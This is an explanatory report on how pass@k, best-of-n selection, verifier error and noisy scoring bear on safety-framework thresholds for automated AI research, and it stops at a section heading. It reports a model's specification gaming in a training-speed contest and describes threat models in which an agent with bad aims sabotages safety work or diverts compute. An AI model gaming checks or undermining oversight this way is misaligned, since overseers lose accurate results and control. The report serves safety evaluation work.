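# How repeated attempts and cheap resampling should count in thresholds for automated AI research

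## What is a threshold for automated AI research, and why does the number of attempts matter?

A safety framework is a policy that commits an AI developer to securing a model better, restricting it or stopping once the model has a certain dangerous capability. Several of these frameworks cover the ability to do AI research. An automation threshold is the level of that ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. To find out whether a model has reached it, developers give the model research tasks and score the results. The same model can fail a task on one run and succeed on the next, so the score depends on how many attempts the developer allows and how it uses the results.

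Suppose a developer gives a model some code that trains a small neural network and asks for a version that runs twice as fast. The developer runs the model fifty times, each time from scratch. Forty-nine runs produce code that crashes or is no faster than the original, and one produces code that runs twice as fast. A script times every result and ranks the fast version first. Can the model do the task?

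An attempt is one independent run of a model on a task, from start to final answer. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In this example, the best estimate of pass@1 is 2 per cent, which most people would call a failure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, even if no one can tell which one did. If the true pass@1 is 2 per cent and the runs are independent, pass@50 is about 64 per cent, so a new batch of fifty attempts would contain a success about 64 per cent of the time.

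Best-of-n means making n attempts and delivering the one that a verifier ranks highest. A verifier is whatever judges an attempt, such as a test suite, a measurement, a proof checker, another model or a person. With a timing script that works, best-of-50 delivers fast code whenever any of the fifty attempts produces it, so it matches pass@50. Without the script, the developer has no basis for choosing among the fifty programs, and a random pick is fast only 2 per cent of the time.

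Many research tasks have no natural pass mark. For example, a model can make code run 1.1 times as fast or ten times as fast. For such tasks, evaluators report score@k, the expected best score among k attempts. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives scores by number of attempts for both thirty-minute and two-hour attempts.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a test similar to the opening one on every model it releases. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe it in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. Anthropic's best models now far exceed that speedup on average, so they don't need fifty attempts to reach it.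 A success rate of one in fifty fits harder tasks, such as speeding up code that many people have already tuned.

The timing script can also overstate an improvement. Timings are noisy, so the fastest of fifty measurements is partly a matter of luck. METR (2026), which set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, re-tested the agents' improvements because the raw best scores overstated the progress. Code can also be fast because it skips part of the work. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a test while missing its purpose. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a similar contest for image classifiers, reports that an audit after the run traced part of the measured gain of Anthropic's model Claude Fable to such gaming.

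A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly accepts. If the rate were 10 per cent in the opening case, the verifier would accept about five of the forty-nine failures, so only one of the six accepted candidates would be a real success. The attempts that cheated might well be the fastest of the six.

### Why AI research has a threshold at all

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of safety frameworks. For example, if a model is found to be able to help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and six of them listed automated AI research as a threat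 they covered. California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

Unlike a weapons recipe, faster training code hurts nobody by itself, and the worry is about where it leads. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback loop that people fear, in which AI systems improve the software that trains AI, the better software yields more capable systems, and these find further improvements. Automated researchers could work around the clock, in as many copies as the available compute (chips, and time on them) can run. Some things also slow the loop, since experiments compete for the same compute and organisations take time to fit new tools into their work. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon gives much the same loop as its reason for testing one of its own models. Its worry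 is that each new model boosts the next under minimal human oversight.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm that could follow. The first comes from the automation itself. As agents take over the work, people see less of how the company builds and tests its systems, and an agent with bad aims, or a rogue employee, has more opportunity to sabotage safety work or divert compute. The second comes from speed, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before governments and safety teams have prepared for them. Clymer, Duan and colleagues call the loop's mechanisms speculative hypotheses and say they are highly uncertain whether rapid improvement would follow.

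In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP examined their case the following month and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI capabilities.

An unreliable model can still speed up the loop, because a better training method is as useful when found on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, provided that somebody recognises it and the search did not cost too much. But retries make oversight harder, because an agent could misbehave in any of the fifty runs. A lab that relies on retries therefore has more to monitor than a lab whose model succeeds on the first attempt.

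### From a test result to a decision

An automation threshold describes something broad, such as doing a researcher's job, which no single test measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains in its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments* that companies begin with a threat model (an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm) and then choose tasks that stand in for the capability. In METR's evaluation report, a task consists of a hardware set-up, written instructions, a scoring function, a starting solution and a reference solution. One task is to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics chip.

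The model then makes its attempts, preferably several and with varied prompts, because its output differs from run to run. Evaluators compare its scores with those of human experts. This comparison is difficult to make fairly because a person's score depends on how much time they had, which resources they could use and what incentive they had to do well. Finally, people at the company judge what the scores mean for the threshold and may add a safety margin for what the tests could have missed.

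Passing such tests is weak evidence that a model can automate AI research, because the tasks last hours and have a clear measure of success, while research also includes deciding which questions deserve an experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking ideas. Failing is more informative, because a model that cannot complete a well-defined exercise is unlikely to replace the people who design such exercises. Developers therefore use many of these tests as rule-out evaluations, meaning that they treat failure as evidence that a model is below a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same reasoning for biological weapons, where a novice performing well below expert level with a model's help counts as evidence that an important barrier remains. The Forum notes that this reasoning assumes the risk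 becomes unacceptable only once the novice's performance comes close to the expert's.

The number of attempts can reverse a decision about whether a model has reached the threshold. With one attempt at the task, the model from the opening case will almost certainly fail, and the developer will treat that failure as evidence that the model is below the threshold. With fifty attempts and a working timer, the same model passes more often than not.

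Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training, time or retries. Much of it happens in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its attempts and selects among them. A loop that starts the model fifty times and keeps the fastest result is a simple scaffold. METR warns that an evaluation without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can do. Rule-out evaluations are especially vulnerable to this error, because they are useful only if the model fails for lack of capability.

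More elicitation is always possible, so evaluators need a stopping point. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. By that standard, fifty attempts are fair if the person or organisation behind the threat would make that many, but excessive if they had the resources for only two.

Rule-out evaluations also stop being useful once they saturate, which happens when models score so high that the test no longer separates them or rules anything out. This can happen somewhat below 100 per cent because, as Anthropic notes, some questions are ambiguous or have no solution. Retries make saturation happen sooner, so a test that looks hard when each model gets one attempt may already be useless when each gets fifty. The developer must then find harder tasks, rely more on judgement, or act as though the model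 might have crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers took such precautions in 2025, adding safeguards after early warning alerts or because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

### The developer as the user

With most dangerous capabilities, the main worry is an outsider. Someone who wants a biological weapon has limited money, may lack training, and has no safe and quick way to find out which of fifty protocols works, so they can miss the one good answer among the bad ones.

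For AI research, the most important user is the developer itself. It has vast amounts of compute and employs people who can write a good test and interpret a strange result. Its code already has test suites and timing tools, built for ordinary engineering, that can serve as verifiers with little extra work. It can also use a model internally before anyone outside has access. An outside customer would pay the listed price for every attempt and could not test the results on the company's code. Retries may therefore be much cheaper inside the lab than anywhere else, and an outside evaluator with a modest budget could easily underestimate what the lab can get from the same model.

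A lab can't always retry freely, because its resources are limited too. Anthropic reports that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, but they still use compute, and a chip running a retry is unavailable for other work. Anthropic has also found that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Fifty candidates are manageable if a script can sort them overnight, but a burden if an engineer has to read each one carefully. Some results can't be checked cheaply at all. METR's example is methods for the first and largest stage of training, where a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before learning how a method affects a leading model.

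### What the answer depends on

Whether an occasional success amounts to a usable ability depends on the success rate of a single attempt, the quality of the verifier, and the cost of a retry. These combine into the cost per verified success, which is the total cost of attempts, checking and mistaken acceptances divided by the number of real successes.

Hypothetical prices show how much the answer can vary. At a success rate of one in fifty and $10 an attempt, the developer pays about $500 for each piece of faster code, plus a little for timing. That is probably less than a day of a skilled engineer's work, so it would be hard to argue that the model cannot do the task. At $1,000 an attempt, the same code costs $50,000, and the engineer is cheaper. If the success rate drops to one in 50,000, even $10 attempts cost about $500,000 per success. If the rate and price are as in the first case,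 but there is no script and the only way to judge a candidate is a $1 million training run, the attempts still cost about $500 but checking them could cost $50 million.

The success rate can also fall as improvements accumulate. METR suggests that if an agent beats a human on a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain, because the agent may be limited in the kinds of improvement it can find. Once it has found those, further runs mostly repeat earlier work. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts at the first speed-up may need five hundred attempts for the next.

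## How does the chance of at least one success grow with more attempts?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and every attempt starts afresh. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, ten attempts contain a success 40 per cent of the time, and a hundred attempts contain one 99.4 per cent of the time. Lower success rates follow the same curve, only later:

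| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

While the chance of at least one success is still small, each extra attempt adds roughly p to it, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. The chance is about 63 per cent at 1/p attempts and about 95 per cent at 3/p. A model that is one-tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance.

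The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that no attempt affects another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this on records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 competition maths problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions little more than chance would produce, so independence describes fresh runs of one model well. But an agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again does not make independent attempts. It could beat the formula by fixing an attempt that nearly worked, or fall short of it by repeating the same mistake. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such methods, which include repairing code after seeing its error messages.

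### Why an average success rate is not enough

Developers usually report one average over many tasks. If a model has a 10 per cent chance on half the tasks in a set and no chance on the rest, its average pass@1 is 5 per cent, as in the first row of the table. But ten attempts per task solve 33 per cent of the set instead of 40, and a hundred attempts solve 50 per cent instead of 99.4. More attempts add nothing after that, because the model has already solved every task it can.

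The same thing happens with real tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which OpenAI's early coding model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36 per cent. Putting that average into the formula gives a 98.8 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Applying the formula to each problem and then averaging gives only 63 per cent, because the easiest problem is usually solved on the first attempt and the hardest takes 200 attempts on average.

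Bay and Yearick prove that, unless every task has the same success rate, applying the formula to an average always overstates the share of tasks that k attempts will solve. The overstatement grows as success rates vary more across tasks. An average pass@1 therefore can't be converted into pass@k. To know how a model would do with fifty attempts, a reader needs the number of successes on each task or a measured pass@50.

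### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts and see whether any succeeds, but a single batch gives only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and used them all. If c of n attempts succeeded, one can ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts would have contained no success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose them from the failures alone, which gives the estimator

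pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two successes in twenty attempts and k = 5, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is about 45 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 10 per cent into the first formula gives 41 per cent. That shortcut is too low on average because it effectively allows the same failed run to appear twice in one group.

The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. At 95 per cent confidence, two successes in twenty attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 32 per cent, and hence with a pass@5 from 6 to 85 per cent. The estimator also cannot be used when k is larger than n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that people misuse it by entering the number of test cases instead of the number of attempts, even though a program that passes 18 of its 20 tests is only one attempt.

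The chance of at least one success also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. An evaluator who tunes the settings for one attempt and then counts successes over a hundred will probably underestimate what the model could achieve in a hundred.

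### What it means when every attempt fails

If no attempt succeeds, the estimator returns zero for every k, even though the model's true success rate may be above zero. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper limit on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n unless n is small. Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, twenty with up to 14 per cent and a hundred with up to 3 per cent.

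This limits what a rule-out evaluation can show. Fifty failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of 5.8 per cent. At that rate, the next fifty attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. So a lab that intends to make fifty attempts learns rather little from an evaluation that also used fifty.

To be confident that fifty attempts have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, the developer has to show that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.1 per cent. That takes around 2,900 consecutive failures on the same task, which is expensive but possible for a thirty-minute coding exercise. Nobody is likely to run that many attempts at a task that occupies a model and several chips for a day. Pooling failures from many tasks helps only if the tasks are similar, because a model could fail a hundred attempts spread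 over ten tasks and still be capable of succeeding fairly often on one of them.

*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a check of this kind on FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. The researcher drew ten problems at random from those that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had never solved, and ran the model 100 more times on each, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. None succeeded. That result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2 per cent on each problem. Ten problems is also a small sample. If a quarter of the unsolved problems had been solvable within those extra attempts, a random ten would have missed all of them about 6 per cent of the time. The result does support Epoch AI's modest conclusion that GPT-5 would not solve a large number of new problems if given another hundred tries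 at each.

### When the score has no pass mark

For tasks with graded scores, score@k (the expected best score from k attempts) replaces pass@k. METR uses score@k for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that it also gave to human experts.

How fast score@k grows depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51 and the best of a thousand 3.24, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. For example, if a model's attempts make some code 1.5 times as fast on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of ten will be about 1.8 times as fast as the original and the best of a hundred about twice as fast.

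Research results needn't be normally distributed, and retries help more than the normal rule predicts when a few attempts do far better than the rest. Suppose 98 per cent of attempts leave the code's speed unchanged and 2 per cent double it. The mean speed is 1.02 times the original and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the normal rule would predict that the best of a hundred attempts averages about 1.37 times the original speed. The true average is 1.87, because a hundred attempts have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one doubling. An evaluator who reports only the mean and standard deviation would miss this.

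With n recorded attempts, one can estimate score@k by averaging the best scores from all possible groups of k attempts. The estimate can't exceed the best recorded result, so it will be too low if a rare large gain didn't occur during the evaluation.

### How whole test sets respond to thousands of attempts

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced a scaling law for coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. This is the same as pass@k averaged over a test set.

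Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems: grade-school maths, competition maths (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming, and repairs to real software. For the first four, they sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from open models, mainly versions of Meta's Llama 3. For the software repairs, where each attempt is a long exchange with tools, they sampled 250 attempts per problem from a DeepSeek coding model.

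Coverage rose steadily on all five. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9 per cent of the MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.44 per cent within 10,000. On the software repairs, coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, compared with 43 per cent for the best system of the time in a single attempt. The gains were largest for very weak models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 per cent of the MATH problems at the first attempt and 57 per cent within 10,000. However, no model in the Pythia family solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

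For most models and tasks, the curve roughly followed

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the test set. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so the law amounts to saying that each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by a constant. The two MATH figures imply a factor of about 3.5 for every tenfold increase. The fit was loose in places, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

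The power law is puzzling at first because on a single problem the chance of continued failure, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it using the same data. Each problem does improve exponentially, but after k attempts the model has solved nearly all the problems with success rates well above 1/k and hardly any with rates well below it. Further progress therefore depends on how many problems have success rates just below 1/k. If the test set has a long tail of harder and harder problems, the average follows a power law, and they prove that its exponent depends on the shape of the tail. Without such a tail, coverage climbs faster.

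The law therefore depends partly on the test set, and a curve fitted to one set of tasks gives little guidance about another. Extrapolating within one set is risky too. Kazdan and colleagues show that the usual method, fitting a straight line to early results on logarithmic axes, forecasts poorly because the points share the same data and the early part of a curve may not follow the later trend. They instead fit a beta distribution of success rates across problems to the raw counts of successes and failures. Its forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. They also recommend spending most of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, since these determine the results at large k. This is probably the most useful technique available for a safety evaluation with a limited budget, though it still depends on an assumption about the shape of a tail that hasn't been observed.

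Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody could have picked out the right answer. Brown and colleagues also chose one answer per MATH problem, taking either the most common answer or the one that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest. The best result rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, have since narrowed the gap between coverage and the accuracy of chosen answers by combining many imperfect judges.

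Some of the coverage may also be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1000 of 63 per cent. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) finds signs of such guessing in the pass@k scores of real models on AIME problems. One proposed remedy is to count an answer only if a language model approves the reasoning, but *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that these judges do not reliably detect planted errors. Luck seems to have mattered less in the original study, where Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions that led to correct answers on the grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90 per cent. Luck also matters less in engineering work, because code that really runs twice as fast is just as valuable if the model found it by chance.

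### Can rare successes become frequent ones?

A lab can use a model's rare successes to train it. If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, fifty attempts at each of a thousand tasks will produce about a thousand successes. The lab can keep the attempts that pass a verifier and train the model on them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this continuously. The model makes a small group of attempts at each problem, a verifier marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. If this works, a model's pass@k before training predicts its pass@1 afterwards, and a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may succeed routinely after one more training run.

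Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives figures that allow a check. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on olympiad-level maths problems and then made 256 attempts at each problem in a separate test set. These are the percentages solved:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
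| After training | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

After training, the model solved slightly more problems in one attempt than it had in four attempts before training, but far fewer than it had in sixteen. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@1 rose from 34.5 to 74.1 per cent, which is again between the untrained model's results for four attempts (61.0) and sixteen (82.0). In both cases, the untrained model's pass@k for some k between 4 and 16 would have been a fair forecast of pass@1 after training, while its pass@256 would have been much too high.

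On FrontierMath's hardest tier, an occasional success by any earlier commercial model was also a good sign that the next one would solve the problem on its first attempt. Before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro attempted the tier's 48 problems, earlier models had together solved 13 of them at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, and 4 of the 35 that no model had solved. This doesn't show that training turned the rare successes into common ones, since easier problems tend to be solved first whatever the method, but that hardly matters for forecasting.

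The table also contains the main evidence against treating pass@k as a forecast. At 256 attempts the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, which Zhou calls pass@k inversion. The overall drop, from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent, is about as large as the variation between training runs and would mean little by itself. But it hides a big loss on problems that the untrained model solved only occasionally. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou looked at those the untrained model solved on fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had a reasonable chance of solving within 256, and found that pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points. There was no inversion on MATH500, where the untrained model already solved nearly everything within 256 attempts.

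Zhou's explanation starts with the small groups of attempts used in training. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 per cent of the time, and training then has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same network and makes its output less varied, so the model can lose the rare correct approach before training rewards it.

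Long training seems to make this worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter maths model through 20 rounds of training on the same problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Between rounds 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a model has two methods, one that solves 90 of 100 problems and another that solves only the remaining 10, and it picks one at random for each attempt. Its pass@1 is 50 per cent and its pass@100 is almost 100. After training, it uses the more successful method 99.9 per cent of the time. Pass@1 rises to about 90 per cent, but pass@100 falls to about 91, because the model almost never uses the method that the last ten problems need.

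Liu (2026) states this as a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each of a model's methods is the only one that works on some problems, then any training step that raises pass@1 by shifting weight between methods must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on methods that do worse than average overall, the untrained model will always overtake the trained one at some number of attempts. Where one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, the first condition fails and training can improve results on all problems at once. The theorem also takes the list of methods as fixed, so it leaves open whether training ever produces a new one.

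Chen, Zheng and colleagues present evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some problems that their model had failed 256 times before training became solvable during it, although more moved in the opposite direction. Part of that gain may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row nearly half the time. A further result is harder to attribute to chance: when the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can enable a model to exceed its original limits, while standard training stalls on problems that yield no correct attempt.

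The inversion can also be avoided. Zhou tried a training variant that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any problem that the untrained model failed in all eight attempts. It raised pass@1 to 29.0 per cent and pass@256 to 73.0 per cent, beating ordinary training on both. These experiments used small models and maths problems with known answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large models doing research. The mechanism probably will, because any lab that trains on small groups of attempts will seldom see a success that happens once in a thousand attempts.

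A success rate of one in ten is a much stronger warning than one in a thousand. At one in ten, a group of eight attempts contains a success more than half the time, and ordinary training can build on it. At one in a thousand, the same training may erase the ability unless the lab deliberately searches for successes by making far more attempts per problem. Labs also keep their earlier models. The version that solves the most problems in 256 attempts may be one from before the final training, and a lab with a good verifier and plenty of compute could use it. An evaluation of only the finished model would miss this.

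## When can the good attempt be told from the bad ones?

A lab can use a rare success only if it can tell that success from the failures. Best-of-n does this by having the model generate n attempts and a verifier accept, reject or score each one. A selection rule then chooses one attempt, such as the first accepted or the highest-scoring, and the system delivers it.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits the chance of delivering a right answer into two factors: the chance that at least one of n attempts is right, and the chance that the procedure chooses a right one if there is one. The first factor, pass@n, rises with every attempt. The second depends on the verifier and tends to fall as n grows, because a larger batch contains more wrong attempts that the verifier could accept.

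Verifiers differ in the mistakes they make. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but people still have to check that it proves the statement they wanted. A test suite runs a program only on the inputs its writers thought of, so it can miss bugs. A measurement, such as a timing or a score on validation data, contains random error. Learned judges, which are reward models or language models prompted for a verdict, can assess almost any output, but their verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct. Majority voting needs no judge because it selects the answer most attempts agree on. It works when the answer is a number but not when it is a long program, because no two attempts will write the same one. Human reviewers notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they are slow and inconsistent.

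A verifier can also reject a correct attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this does less damage than accepting a wrong one, because the lab can make more attempts. A verifier that rejects half of the correct attempts doubles the number needed. A wrong acceptance, however, ends the search with a bad result.

### How many accepted attempts are right

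Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts. The verifier accepts 90 per cent of right attempts (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right, and the verifier accepts 45 of them along with about 47 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 49 per cent of the accepted attempts are right, even though the verifier classifies about 95 per cent of all attempts correctly.

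With success rate p, sensitivity s and false acceptance rate f, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table gives this share for a sensitivity of 90 per cent:

| Success rate of one attempt | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

A verifier is useful only if its false acceptance rate is well below the model's success rate. A test suite with f = 5 per cent works well for a model that succeeds half the time, since 95 per cent of what it accepts is right. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the same suite accepts about fifty wrong attempts for every right one.

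More attempts don't help with this. Imagine that the lab checks attempts one at a time and delivers the first that the verifier accepts. Whether that happens on attempt 1 or attempt 40, the accepted attempt is a fresh draw that happened to pass, so its chance of being right is the share in the table. Further attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. If A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that it accepts a given attempt, the chance of delivering a right answer within n attempts is

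[ps / A] × [1 − (1 − A)^n]

which can never exceed ps / A. In the example with p and f both at 5 per cent, ten attempts deliver a right answer 30 per cent of the time, a wrong one 32 per cent and nothing 38 per cent. Fifty attempts deliver a right answer 48 per cent of the time and a wrong one 51 per cent, although pass@50 is 92 per cent. Iyengar proves that picking at random among all the accepted attempts gives the same result.

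Across a mixture of tasks, long searches do even worse. The verifier soon accepts something on the easy tasks, so the tasks still open after ten attempts are mostly hard ones, where p is low and an accepted attempt is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the truth. They subtracted a penalty for each wrong program delivered. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with the attempts themselves counted as free, and it was zero for some weak models when the penalty was high. They also found that several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, with any number of attempts.

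A verifier's error rate also depends on the model it checks. On the same exercises, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. A weaker model's accepted programs can still be wrong more often, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because it writes more wrong programs in the first place. Suppose the tests accepted every correct program, and the weak and strong models had invented success rates of 10 and 90 per cent. By the formula, 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97 per cent of the strong model's. A lab therefore can't measure a test suite's false acceptance rate once and reuse the figure for its next model.

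A judge's scores can be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. If the highest scores are also the most reliable, choosing the top-scoring attempt works better than choosing any accepted one, and more attempts help because they produce more top scores. This method fails when the judge gives its very highest scores to some kind of wrong answer. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, Iyengar found that delivering the repair with the highest judge score beat every fixed pass mark when there were two or more attempts. With only one attempt, a pass mark of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected good repairs and there was no other attempt to deliver.

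### When the best score is partly luck

Measurement error also tends to make the winning attempt look better than it is. Suppose ten attempts vary in real quality with a standard deviation of 1, and measuring them adds random error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18 higher than the average attempt. But only half of the variance in the scores comes from real quality, so on average only half of that lead, or 1.09, is real. If the attempts did not differ in quality at all, the entire lead would come from measurement error.

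More attempts still help here, but only half as much as they seem to. The best of a hundred attempts appears to be 3.55 better, but the actual improvement is 1.77.

A lab can correct the inflated figure by measuring the winner again on fresh data. The new error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the second measurement averages 1.09. This works only if the lab has already chosen the winner and takes a single new measurement, because re-measuring the top five and reporting the best result would bring back some of the inflation. Re-measuring corrects the reported gain but doesn't improve the choice. To choose better, the lab can measure every candidate several times before picking. With four measurements each, the true gain from the best of ten averages 1.38, about the same as from the best of 24 attempts measured once. The extra measurements are worthwhile whenever a measurement takes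 far fewer resources than an attempt.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied repeated selection on noisy scores. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving school maths problems. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small test set reused every round. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the loop. With a test set of 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on those 600 questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

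After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, so the loop had many chances to pick a bad one that scored well by luck. The reported gain could therefore be large even where little real improvement remained to be made. When GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, started from its own best earlier program and used 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

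Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and took only a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final instructions, and a larger test set improved them on one task but not on another. It was therefore easier to report gains honestly than to select better instructions. Hu and Tang did not test agents or coding, but *AIRA_2* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Earlier experiments had shown that such agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final entry by its true test score instead of its validation score.

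### Adding judges

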